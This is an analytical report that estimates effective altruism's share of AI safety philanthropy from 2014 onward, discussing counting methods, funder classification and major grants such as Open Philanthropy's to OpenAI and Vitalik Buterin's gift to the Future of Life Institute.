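# How much of AI safety philanthropy comes from effective altruism: estimates from 2014 to 2026

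## What the share measures and how it is calculated

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, especially catastrophic harm from the most capable systems. People in the field study alignment (how to make a system do what its developers and users intend), test models for dangerous abilities, and propose rules for the companies that build them. Governments and AI companies pay for some of this work. Philanthropic foundations, funds and individual donors pay for much of the rest, usually through grants to nonprofits, university groups or individual researchers.

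Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and careers. A group of Oxford academics coined the name in 2011, according to *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff's history of the donors and organisations concerned with extreme AI risks. Campos and Schiff describe EA as "increasingly influential and even dominant" in this area of philanthropy. EA's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

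To put a number on that dominance, one divides EA-linked dollars by all philanthropic dollars for AI safety in the same year:

share = EA-linked giving ÷ (EA-linked giving + all other philanthropic giving for AI safety)

No official series exists for either figure. People have published a handful of tallies, mostly by adding up grants in funders' databases, and a reader who wants the share usually has to calculate it from them.

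When most of the recorded money comes from EA-linked funders, overlooking money from other funders distorts the share more than overlooking the same amount from EA-linked ones. In a hypothetical year, a compiler finds $80 million from EA-linked funders and $20 million from everyone else, a share of 80%. If the compiler missed another $20 million from EA-linked funders, the true share is 100/120, or 83%. If the missing $20 million came from outside EA, the true share is 80/120, or 67%. The second error is four times as large, and records of non-EA funding are also harder to find.

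### Which money belongs in the total

Anyone estimating the share has to decide what work counts as AI safety. Stephen McAleese's tally, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, covers research on risks from advanced AI, including risks to human survival, and leaves out work on the labour market, fairness, privacy, ethics and disinformation. Campos and Schiff similarly distinguish philanthropy for extreme risks from the AI ethics community, which focuses on bias, accountability and transparency. They also warn that such broad descriptions mischaracterise many people and organisations on both sides.

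In this report, the core field means work on catastrophic or existential risks from advanced AI, which is the boundary most tallies use. The wide field also includes philanthropy for AI ethics, fairness, labour effects and public-interest governance. These labels, like the narrow and broad counts below, are this report's own and do not appear in the tallies. The EA share is lower in the wide field because most of the added money comes from foundations with no EA ties.

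A single funder's budget can also cover more than one field. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of who funds the field, lists the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic with an expected $100 million in 2026. That figure is the maximum Macroscopic has announced for all its focus areas, including animal welfare.

The share excludes government budgets because they are tax money, which no donor chose to give. If included, they would outweigh the donations. In April 2023 the UK government announced £100 million for a taskforce on AI models. That was more than the combined AI safety giving that year of Open Philanthropy ($46 million) and the next-largest fund ($30 million), on McAleese's figures.

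The share also excludes companies' own safety teams, because a firm that pays its researchers is buying work that it directs and can use, and the money stays within the business. McAleese estimated this spending separately at about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million, by multiplying the size of the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture by typical salaries and roughly doubling the result to cover overheads. Grants that companies make to outside researchers are closer to philanthropy, so anyone compiling an estimate has to state whether it includes them.

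Some funds mix money from all of these sources. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. Only that $5 million is included when calculating the share. Philanthropic money in the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is harder to count. The project's fund of over £27 million has philanthropic backers alongside Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and others, and Manifund notes that nobody has published how much each contributed.

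### Which funders count as EA-linked

The narrow count treats a funder as EA-linked only if it grew out of EA institutions or its founders set it up on EA principles. The broad count also includes funders that have close social or intellectual ties to EA but a separate identity.

| Funder | What it is | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, mainly with Moskovitz and Tuna's money | Yes | Yes |
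| Long-Term Future Fund | Began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism | Yes | Yes |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors, with some funds of its own; since 2018 | Yes | Yes |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit, formerly Polaris Ventures; since 2019 | Yes | Yes |
| FTX Future Fund | Fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX; 2022 only | Yes | Yes |
| Giving What We Can members | People who pledge at least 10% of their lifetime income | Yes | Yes |
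| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant process, mainly with the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn; since 2019 | No | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute | Nonprofit that received $10 million from Elon Musk in 2015 | No | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps; since 2023 | No | Yes |
| Manifund | Open platform for funding projects; since 2023 | No | Yes |

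Any such list is open to an objection that a reader made in a comment on Jacco's *Historical EA funding data*, a tally of EA giving across all causes. The reader argued that being "an EA funder" is not binary, because all sorts of funders support charities that most people would call EA, and proposed counting who pays for each charity or project instead. The compiler of two earlier versions of the tally agreed in principle but had found the data for that far harder to get than expected. Compilers therefore sort by funder, and have to judge which funders count as EA.

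The share also depends on whether we classify the donor or the organisation. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63.13 million in its main round, and Manifund reports that Moskovitz is paying $29.03 million of it. None of that round enters the narrow count if we classify by organisation, but 46% of it arguably does if we classify by donor.

Advised giving, in which one organisation directs someone else's money, poses the same problem. Most of the money Longview moves comes from wealthy clients whom it advises on grants, and the narrow count includes that money as EA-linked whatever the clients' views.

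### When a grant counts

In 2021 Open Philanthropy made an $11 million grant, spread over five years, to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. The full $11 million counts toward 2021 on a commitment basis, while $2.2 million counts toward each of the five years on a spending basis. Tallies built from grant databases mostly use commitments because the databases list each grant's award date and full amount. McAleese cites the CHAI grant to explain why Open Philanthropy's annual totals vary so much.

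Counting a large multi-year EA-linked grant entirely in the year it is awarded raises that year's share and lowers the share in the years after, even if every funder's spending is steady. So I trust an average over several years more than the figure for any single year.

 

Awards also include money that has been approved but not yet paid. This hardly matters for Coefficient Giving, which reports that over 99.5% of the grants it conditionally approves end up receiving funding. It matters a great deal for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. By late September 2026, the foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, according to press reports that Manifund cites.

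### Money that passes through two funds

Regranting means passing one funder's money through another fund, and it leads to double counting when both list the same dollars. McAleese reports that Open Philanthropy gave $3.1 million in 2023 to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects. Open Philanthropy records this transfer, and the fund records its own grants to researchers, which it pays for partly with the same money. Adding both sets of records counts the $3.1 million as $6.2 million. McAleese corrects for this by deleting the transfer from Open Philanthropy's side.

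Double counting between two EA-linked funds always raises the share. If EA-linked funders actually gave $50 million out of $100 million in some year, counting the $3.1 million twice would add it to both the numerator and the denominator, raising the share from 50% to 51.5% (53.1/103.1).

The actual records don't show how much of Good Ventures' 2023 funding went to the Long-Term Future Fund. Good Ventures lists $3.15 million in February for EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund. Of this, $150,000 was for operating costs, and the rest was for regranting through both the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the EA community. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds* (2023) records another $3.37 million in May, and Good Ventures lists $5.03 million more in December, again for both funds and for operations. The three awards total about $11.5 million. McAleese's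 $3.1 million could be the Long-Term Future Fund's share of all three, or it could be the February award, including the EA Infrastructure Fund's share.

McAleese estimates that about two thirds of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants went to AI safety, so only about $2.1 million of the $3.1 million would belong in an AI safety tally. Open Philanthropy also filed the February and May awards under growing the EA community, and the December award under growing the community of people focused on global catastrophic risks, rather than under AI safety. A compiler who searches only its AI safety grants would miss these awards, so subtracting them would remove money that was not in the total.

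Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the fund's own money in 2022, according to EA Funds' *April 2023* (2023) grant report, so the overlap was large. When a grant has several donors, deleting the whole grant removes too much money. Jacco criticizes an earlier tally for this, because its compiler seemed to drop every GiveWell grant that Open Philanthropy had helped fund, including other donors' contributions.

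### Where the figures come from

Most of the data comes from public grant databases. EA Funds' database covers only public grants, and lists the fund, recipient, amount and a project summary for each (*EA Funds has a public grants database*). Manifund found about 123 grants and $4.9 million missing from the Long-Term Future Fund's entries when it compared them with EA Funds' own payout chart.

Coefficient Giving says in *Our Process for Publishing Grants* that it publishes the "vast majority" of its grants, typically within a few months. It withholds some to protect recipients' safety or privacy and groups some similar grants into one entry. A $160 million grant to an organisation named Resolution, which Coefficient Giving announced in July 2026, was still missing from its database on November 1. Totals for recent years therefore grow as grants are added, and an estimate made too early understates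 how much the largest EA-linked funder gave.

US tax filings, chiefly the Form 990 that nonprofits submit each year, include some grants that funders do not advertise. The US figures for a given year are not complete until about two years after it ends, according to the *Grants data fact sheet* from Candid, a nonprofit that collects data on foundations. The filings also may not show who chose the recipient. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* says that it typically recommends grants that other entities then pay. These entities include the Good Ventures Foundation and donor-advised funds (charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes) at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and National Philanthropic Trust. Those last two institutions are named as the payers in their own filings.

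Funders' announcements come out sooner, but many describe planned giving. Individual gifts are the worst-documented category, since individual donors keep no public database. McAleese put Giving What We Can members' donations to AI safety at about $1 million a year by taking their total giving in 2021, $22.7 million, and estimating what fraction went to the cause. One anonymous cryptocurrency donor gave far more than that in 2021, $15.6 million, to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations.

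Manifund has tried to combine all of this in Trace, a database it launched in August 2026. At launch, Trace covered $2.8 billion across more than 4,500 grants (*Announcing Trace*). This broad coverage makes the data less precise. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels, some perhaps wrongly, and that the figures for funders that do not report are best guesses. For AISTOF, only 9% of the estimated $47 million consists of itemised grants.

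### Who compiles the tallies

EA researchers and community members produce many of the counts, usually for practical reasons. McAleese wanted to help people find funding for AI safety work. Jacco wanted to know whether EA giving as a whole was growing. Jacco first concluded that it had declined steadily since 2022, but withdrew that conclusion after readers supplied figures for more funders.

Funders use the numbers for their own purposes. Manifund writes its digest for applicants, donors and people who want jobs in grantmaking. In August 2023, calebp's *EA Funds organisational update* set out changes to make EA Funds more independent of Open Philanthropy, partly so that small and medium-sized projects would rely less on a single funder.

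Critics also ask about dependence, but for the field as a whole. Campos and Schiff argue that a movement with a few wealthy donors takes on the risks those donors pose, citing the scandal around FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried. They think a broader base of support might make the movement more resilient.

None of these purposes requires a full count of money from outside EA. McAleese says his analysis focuses on EA funds and the leading AI companies, which is reasonable for a guide to funding but makes any EA share calculated from it too high. Such an analysis can miss grants like the one in the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* entry, which lists $450,000 over 2025 and 2026 for meetings at which leading scientists discuss how to reduce risks from AI. This is core-field work, but Packard files it under "Special Initiatives" and "Just Societies", where someone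 adding up the databases of EA funders would have no reason to look.

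## The first counts, 2014 to 2017

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) was the first tally. It added up what organisations spent on AI safety, regardless of who paid for it, and did not use grant databases. The research group AI Impacts republished it.

The compiler included self-described AI safety projects and others that people in the field identified as such. For organisations that worked on AI safety only part of the time, the compiler estimated what fraction of their projects qualified. The tally is on a spending basis, counting money in the year of the work. For companies, the compiler asked around about how much time researchers spent on safety and multiplied by a rough $300,000 per researcher, including overheads and computing. The tally covers only the core field, leaving out near-term AI policy and work on verification or transparency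 that people did for other reasons.

The last column below gives the published totals. The split by type of organisation is a calculation from the budgets behind them.

| Year | Nonprofits ($m) | Universities and institutes ($m) | Companies ($m) | Published total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 2015 | 1.65 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 3.28 |
| 2016 | 2.09 | 2.85 | 1.60 | 6.56 |
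| 2017 (forecast) | 3.27 | 4.70 | 2.10 | 10.5 |

In 2014 the AI safety field consisted of two organisations: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had explicit AI safety programmes, though MIRI was still the largest research group, with seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million.

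The 2017 row is a forecast from February of that year, which the compiler called "a very loose guess". The published total is $10.5 million, but McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives the same tally's 2017 total as about $9 million. The most likely reason for the difference is the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. It had not published figures for 2017, so the compiler assumed $1 million, but only for the charts showing how the money was distributed. The individual budgets add up to $10.1 million with that guess and $9.1 million without it. The remaining $0.4 million has no obvious explanation. The calculations below use $9 million.

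The tally doesn't show what share came from EA, because it lists who spent the money but mostly not who donated it. Some of the early money clearly came from outside EA. Campos and Schiff describe the investor Peter Thiel as MIRI's lead donor around the time DeepMind's founders were looking for backers, which was before the EA movement had a name.

### Elon Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute

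In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a young, volunteer-run nonprofit in Boston, for a worldwide research programme on keeping AI beneficial (Galef, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*). FLI had just held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI and published an open letter signed by leading AI researchers. Musk's gift was about twice what the whole field spent in 2014 and 2015 combined.

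FLI awarded the first part of the money through an open competition. Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July 2015 FLI chose 37 to share about $7 million over up to three years (Kumar 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). It kept the other $4 million of Musk's gift for later. The winners included projects on learning human preferences from behaviour and one on making AI systems explain their decisions. FLI also funded work on the economic effects of AI and on human control of weapons. A strict count of the core field would leave out some of this work.

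Musk's contribution to this round was capped at $6 million, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. Open Philanthropy's staff had worked with FLI throughout the competition and thought that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. FLI also had to distribute Musk's money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, so it could not spend it all if it chose any projects lasting only one or two years. Open Philanthropy's money let FLI fund these shorter projects.

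Open Philanthropy therefore supplied 17% of the round (1.186/7.186), which is also the EA share on the narrow count. On the broad count, the EA share is 100% if we classify by organisation, because FLI counts as EA-linked, and 17% if we classify by donor and treat Musk as an outsider. I don't know of another case in these years where the EA share depends so heavily on the classification.

Donors' ties to EA also don't always match those of their recipients. Two years later, Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reported that eight grants had gone to people or organisations within the EA community, which would have been somewhat likely to do similar work anyway. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the bar for funding before Open Philanthropy contributed. Many of the three-year projects received an average of around $60,000 a year,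 less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost.

Musk was probably the largest single source of the field's spending in 2016. The tally assumes that FLI's grantees spent 37% of their grants in 2016 and nothing in 2015, because university bureaucracies take months to pass money on. That share of Musk's $6 million is $2.2 million, or about 45% of the $5 million that nonprofits, universities and institutes spent in 2016.

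One of the awards shows how easily a donor can be overlooked. The Future of Humanity Institute and a Cambridge research centre shared £1 million for a joint project. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) credits only Musk in its headline, but its text also names Open Philanthropy. The tally's compiler listed the project under the Oxford institute and left it out of FLI's figures to avoid counting it twice.

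### Open Philanthropy's first grants

According to Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Open Philanthropy entered the field in 2015, when few other donors were interested in it. At first its staff saw too little activity to justify a full-time specialist. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the organisation at the time, wrote in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* (2016) that the FLI competition changed their minds. They hired Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI administer the grants, and made AI a major priority for 2016. Karnofsky warned that this would not necessarily mean a large amount of grantmaking.

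Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants for 2016 at about $11 million, out of more than $100 million recommended across all causes. About half, $5,555,550 over five years, went to launch CHAI, a research group at Berkeley (Open Philanthropy, 2016). CHAI also received non-EA money from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, which *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* lists with FLI among the centre's other funders.

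MIRI got much less. Open Philanthropy extensively reviewed five of MIRI's best papers and results, then gave it $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about its research. In 2017 Open Philanthropy raised its support to $3.75 million over three years.

These commitments differ greatly from the tally's figures, which count spending. The tally lists $50,000 for CHAI in 2016 and $500,000 in 2017, while counting by commitment places the whole $5.6 million in 2016. Open Philanthropy committed more that year than the $6.56 million the entire field spent. It had therefore overtaken Musk in new commitments in 2016, although his earlier gift still paid for more of the work.

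Even the $11 million depends on how grants are dated. Karnofsky counted grants when Open Philanthropy approved them, often months before it completed them. riceissa (2017) lists the organisation's grants by award date, and only about $6.6 million of the AI grants on that list fall in 2016. The list dates two of the grants Karnofsky counted to 2017, $2.4 million to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms and $2 million to the Future of Humanity Institute. Adding Karnofsky's total for 2016 to the list's total for 2017 would therefore count $4.4 million twice.

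### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $10 million a year for three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory less than two years old. The $30 million total was more than three times the tally's forecast for the entire field in 2017, but the grant came a month too late to be included in the tally.

Karnofsky reports in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* that Open Philanthropy's AI grants for the year came to about $40 million, which leaves about $10 million excluding OpenAI. The best available proxy for everyone else's giving is about $7 million, which is the tally's $9 million minus the $2.1 million it attributes to company researchers. The shares below are calculated from those figures.

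| How the OpenAI grant is counted in 2017 | Open Philanthropy ($m) | Everyone else ($m) | Total ($m) | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 10 | 7 | 17 | 59% |
| Spread over three years | 20 | 7 | 27 | 74% |
| Recorded at once | 40 | 7 | 47 | 85% |

The $7 million is the weakest number here. It is a forecast of spending, but it is compared with Open Philanthropy's commitments. It is too high because Open Philanthropy had paid for some of that spending, but it also leaves out money that arrived later in 2017. The *Timeline of AI safety* mentions donations to MIRI from people who had become rich from cryptocurrency, and a new grants programme at the nonprofit Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which Jaan Tallinn funded.

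Without the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy's share would be 74% if everyone else gave $3.5 million and 42% if they gave $14 million. With the whole grant recorded at once, the share would fall only from 92% to 74%. Including one very large grant therefore makes the result look more certain than the data justify.

Spreading the grant also adds $10 million to each of the next two years.

### Whether it was safety money

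Open Philanthropy filed the grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", so a tally built from its database includes the full amount unless the compiler removes it. But the grant was general support, which OpenAI could spend on any of its work. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) acknowledged that most of that work was "on advancing the state of the art in technical AI research".

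The tally forecast that OpenAI would spend $450,000 on safety work in 2017, the cost of about one and a half researchers. That is less than 5% of one year's payment from Open Philanthropy's grant. If only that amount counts as safety money, Open Philanthropy's share for the year is 60%, almost the same as without the grant. The forecast is only a rough guide, since it predates the grant, which may have led OpenAI to hire more safety staff.

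A sceptic can even argue that the grant paid for faster progress in AI and so helped create the risk it was supposed to reduce. Campos and Schiff treat this as a structural problem for the whole field, whose members have tried to improve safety by taking part in the laboratories that build the most capable systems.

Open Philanthropy defended the grant mainly as a way to gain influence, and expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a broader proposal, under which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to push for alignment research where there was promising work to do.

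It also explained why the sum was so large. If AI systems capable of transforming society arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably influence the outcome far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. OpenAI also had other substantial sources of money, so it would not become dependent on one funder, which was a worry with Open Philanthropy's other grantees in the field.

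Open Philanthropy disclosed on the page that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties are a reason not to rely only on the funder's judgement of the grant, though they don't settle how to classify it.

I think the defence justifies counting the grant if the share is meant to show who controls philanthropic money intended to reduce AI risk, because reducing that risk was Open Philanthropy's purpose. But most of the grant should be left out if the aim is to show who pays for safety research.

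The same choice matters far more for OpenAI's other donors. OpenAI launched in December 2015 with $1 billion in pledges from Musk and other backers. Its stated mission was to build safe AI and spread the benefits widely, so anyone classifying donations by stated purpose could count the entire $1 billion as AI safety philanthropy. Adding it to the FLI round would cut Open Philanthropy's share of the 2015 commitments from 17% to about 0.1%.

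That figure is unsuitable because pledged money may never be paid and most of OpenAI's work was not safety research. But the second objection also applies to Open Philanthropy's $30 million. An estimate that includes that grant but omits other donations to OpenAI counts only the laboratory's EA-linked donor. Suppose, for illustration, that the backers had paid their $1 billion evenly over ten years. With the Open Philanthropy grant spread over three years, adding $100 million to other donors' giving in 2017 would lower Open Philanthropy's share from 74% to 16%. Leaving out all donations to OpenAI would make it 59%.

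## Open Philanthropy's dominance and the growth of smaller funds, 2018 to 2021

The Centre for Effective Altruism's tally ended with its forecast for 2017. The commonly cited estimates for the next few years either count only EA money or give a very wide range. During those years Open Philanthropy remained the largest funder, and two smaller funds became regular sources of grants. In 2021, a single gift of cryptocurrency was worth more on paper than all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants combined.

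### Estimates for 2019 and 2020

The best-known estimate is that EA donors gave about $40 million to AI in 2019, roughly 10% of the $416 million they gave across all causes. It comes from *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), an article by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice based on EA ideas.

Most of the estimate comes from Open Philanthropy's grants database. The compiler averaged the grants over 2017 to 2019, because many of them last three years or more, and made some minor adjustments. The compiler guessed that all other donors to AI, biosecurity, the EA community and similar causes gave a total of $30 million a year, after roughly adding up donations from the medium-sized donors they knew of, and then divided that sum among the causes based on their impressions. The article calls its figures "extremely rough estimates".

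The three-year window includes Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Unless the adjustments removed it, that grant accounts for $10 million a year, or a quarter of the estimate, and excluding donations to OpenAI would lower the estimate to about $30 million a year.

80,000 Hours deliberately left out donors who don't give under the banner of EA, so neither figure shows EA's share of AI safety philanthropy. EA's share in 2019 would be 89% (40/45) if those donors gave $5 million to AI safety, and 50% if they gave $40 million. The article also doesn't name the medium-sized donors, so it's unclear whether Jaan Tallinn is among them. The $40 million EA figure may therefore fall between the narrow and broad counts.

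The same article also gives a figure of $83 million for AI, which includes $43 million for the labour of about 430 highly engaged EA members, valued at a guessed $100,000 a year each. The $43 million doesn't belong in a count of philanthropy, and grants already paid some of those people's salaries.

In *The Precipice*, a 2020 book about risks to humanity's survival, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated total spending on reducing AI risk that year at between $10 million and $50 million, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. The book came out early in 2020, so the range can only describe the rough scale of spending at the time.

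Dividing one estimate by the other doesn't give a reliable figure for EA's share. $40 million from EA would be 80% of the total at the top of Ord's range and 400%, which is impossible, at the bottom. The two estimates also cover different years and probably different kinds of work, so even the 80% is little better than a guess.

The yearly *AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, by a donor who writes as Larks, was the most detailed guide to the field in this period. Larks assessed organisations' research and finances to decide where to donate. The reviews are useful for checking how much money a particular recipient had available to spend, but Larks did not design them to measure how much of the field's money came from EA.

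### Open Philanthropy's grants from year to year

A few large awards can dominate Open Philanthropy's grants in a given year. In January 2019, for example, it awarded $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The centre studies AI and national security broadly, so an estimate of AI safety funding could reasonably include all, some or none of this money.

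The published totals put rough limits on the years in between:

| Period | Open Philanthropy's AI grants | How calculated |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About $40m | Karnofsky's total |
| 2018 and 2019 together | At most about $80m | Three years at 80,000 Hours' $40m, minus 2017 |
| 2020 to 2022 together | At least about $170m | McAleese's total since 2017, minus the other rows |
| 2023 | About $46m | McAleese's total |

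The first three rows come to about $290 million over six years, or $48 million a year. The third row is the least certain. McAleese puts the total since 2017 at about $336 million, but his definition of AI safety may differ from those of the other two sources, and if his total includes part of 2024, some of the $170 million belongs to that year. Even so, the table suggests that Open Philanthropy's giving grew a lot after 2019.

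The two five-year awards to the Center for Human-Compatible AI show how a single year's total can mislead. If the awards are counted when committed, they add $5.6 million in 2016, nothing for the next four years, and $11 million in 2021. If they are counted as spent, they add $1.1 million a year and then $2.2 million a year.

McAleese found that giving by the major funders rose by an average of about $13 million a year. The 2021 award, a renewed grant, was nearly that large, so a reader could mistake it for a year's growth in the whole field.

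### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund mostly makes grants too small for Open Philanthropy, such as support for someone changing careers or doing a few months of independent research. Its median AI safety grant is $25,000, compared with $257,000 at Open Philanthropy. The fund also pays for work on pandemics and other long-term risks.

The fund matters more to the number of people in the field than to total funding. McAleese estimated that it had spent about $10 million on AI safety since 2017, including $4.3 million in 2023. That leaves less than $6 million for 2017 to 2022, or about $1 million a year. Omitting the fund would barely change the EA share in any of those years.

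Open Philanthropy supplied about half of the fund's money. Most of the rest came directly from individual donors and did not depend on Open Philanthropy's judgement. Most of these donors were still giving to a fund run by an EA organisation, though, and the narrow count includes all of the fund's money anyway.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes mainly Jaan Tallinn's money, usually holds two rounds a year. Its median AI safety grant is $100,000, between the other two funders' medians.

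SFF was still small in this period. McAleese estimates its AI safety grants since 2019 at about $53 million, of which $30 million came in 2023, leaving an average of at most about $6 million a year for 2019 to 2022. Tallinn also had much less to give than Dustin Moskovitz. McAleese estimates Tallinn's fortune at about $900 million and Moskovitz's at over $12 billion.

SFF allocates most of its money through the S-process, in which software simulates how a group of people would divide a budget. The S stands for simulation. It works roughly as follows:

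1. Organisations apply, and SFF appoints a small panel of recommenders to evaluate them.
2. For each applicant, each recommender enters how valuable the first dollars would be and how quickly that value falls as the applicant receives more.
3. The software gives each recommender an imaginary budget. The recommenders take turns giving small amounts to whichever applicant they think would make the best use of the next dollar, taking into account what the others have already given.
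4. The recommenders discuss their disagreements, revise their numbers and run the simulation again.
5. Tallinn and any other donors decide how much they want to rely on each recommender, which determines how much real money follows that person's choices.
6. The donors look at the result, make any changes they want and pay the grants.

Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, have $100,000 each. Ana thinks a research group should get its first $100,000 before anyone else gets anything, but that it has little use for more. Ben has already given the group $60,000. Using Ana's numbers, the software then adds only $40,000 and gives her other $60,000 to the next-best applicant. If they had chosen separately, the group could have ended up with $160,000.

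The process also lets one enthusiastic recommender fund a project that the rest of the panel would reject, so the choice of recommenders is important. This also makes it harder to say whose money a grant is, because Tallinn supplies most of the money but the recommenders make most of the funding decisions.

### Whether Tallinn's money is EA-linked

One argument for counting SFF as effective altruist funding is that it shares recipients and grantmakers with other funders in the movement. SFF and Open Philanthropy both funded Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center and FAR AI, among others, and SFF has given money to the Long-Term Future Fund. Oliver Habryka, one of SFF's first recommenders, was also a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund. If the share is meant to show how many independent views shape the field, it would be odd to treat SFF as a complete outsider.

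Tallinn's interest in AI risk, however, did not come from EA. He became concerned around 2009, before EA had a name, after reading essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. He later built institutions of his own. The EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, lists him as one of FLI's five founders.

Tallinn also chose his own strategy. He invested in Anthropic and DeepMind, and he told a podcast in late 2023 that safety research would not be ready in time, so he would focus on regulation and perhaps on hiring lobbyists (quoted in Bordelon 2024, *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*). EA members also work at AI companies and on regulation, so this does not separate him sharply from EA. But it does suggest that he would have kept funding the field if Open Philanthropy had stopped.

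That is a good reason to exclude Tallinn when measuring how much the field depends on EA institutions (the narrow count) and to include him when measuring how many different outlooks its funders have (the broad count). The difference is noticeable even when SFF is small. For example, if funders in the narrow count gave $40 million in a year, SFF gave $6 million and everyone else gave $10 million, the EA share would be 71% on the narrow count (40/56) and 82% on the broad count (46/56).

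### Vitalik Buterin's gift

In May 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum, gave FLI coins of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, which he had apparently received as a gift only days earlier. FLI, which had started the year with $2.4 million, told Bordelon that the gift was worth $665.8 million. By McAleese's figures, that is about twice what Open Philanthropy has given to AI safety since 2017.

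FLI could not turn the gift's full value into cash, because selling a lot of a thinly traded coin lowers its price. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a collection of the organisation's tax filings, shows a loss of $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021. Subtracting this loss from the gift's value leaves about $542 million.

Some of that was probably still in cryptocurrency. Intellispect, another site that publishes tax data, shows that FLI ended 2021 with $78 million in cash and savings, $335 million in securities not publicly traded, and $124 million in "other assets", which could include unsold coins. FLI then lost another $151 million on its investments in 2022. If that loss was entirely on Buterin's gift, the gift was ultimately worth about $391 million. The true figure is probably between the two estimates, well below the $665 million that people usually quote.

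The table below tracks the money in FLI's financial records. The 2021 figures come from the tax filing. The rest come from accounts that FLI submitted to the German parliament's lobbying register: Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* for 2022, its *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024, and its *Financial Statements* for 2025.

| Year | Contributions received ($m) | Grants made ($m) | Total spending ($m) | Net assets at year end ($m) |
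|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 670.5 | 13.5 | 16.1 | 537.1 |
| 2022 | 0.02 | 372.7 | 379.0 | 11.6 |
| 2023 | 4.9 | 9.2 | 16.3 | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 17.4 | 5.1 |
| 2025 | 45.2 | 26.7 | 46.2 | 4.3 |

FLI moved at least half of its 2022 grants to its own affiliates, so this table may give the impression that it gave away more of Buterin's money that year than it did. It gave $162.6 million to the Lightcone Foundation, according to Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile on a grant-search site, and $25 million to the Future of Life Foundation, which starts new organisations. Kindora dates both transfers, about $188 million in total, to 2025, but the recipients' filings, as Siviq and Cause IQ reproduce them, put them in 2022.

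The Lightcone Foundation mainly holds money. Its only grant in 2022 was $10 million to a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and it still had $147.7 million at the end of the year. All four of its directors, including Tallinn, also sat on FLI's board.

Those two transfers leave about $185 million of FLI's 2022 grants, only a small part of which seems to have gone to outside projects. FLI's spokesperson told Bordelon that the "vast majority" of the gift had gone to a donor-advised fund and to nonprofits that mainly manage assets. FLI also says in *Finances* that the gift serves partly as an endowment and that Buterin has no role in FLI's decisions.

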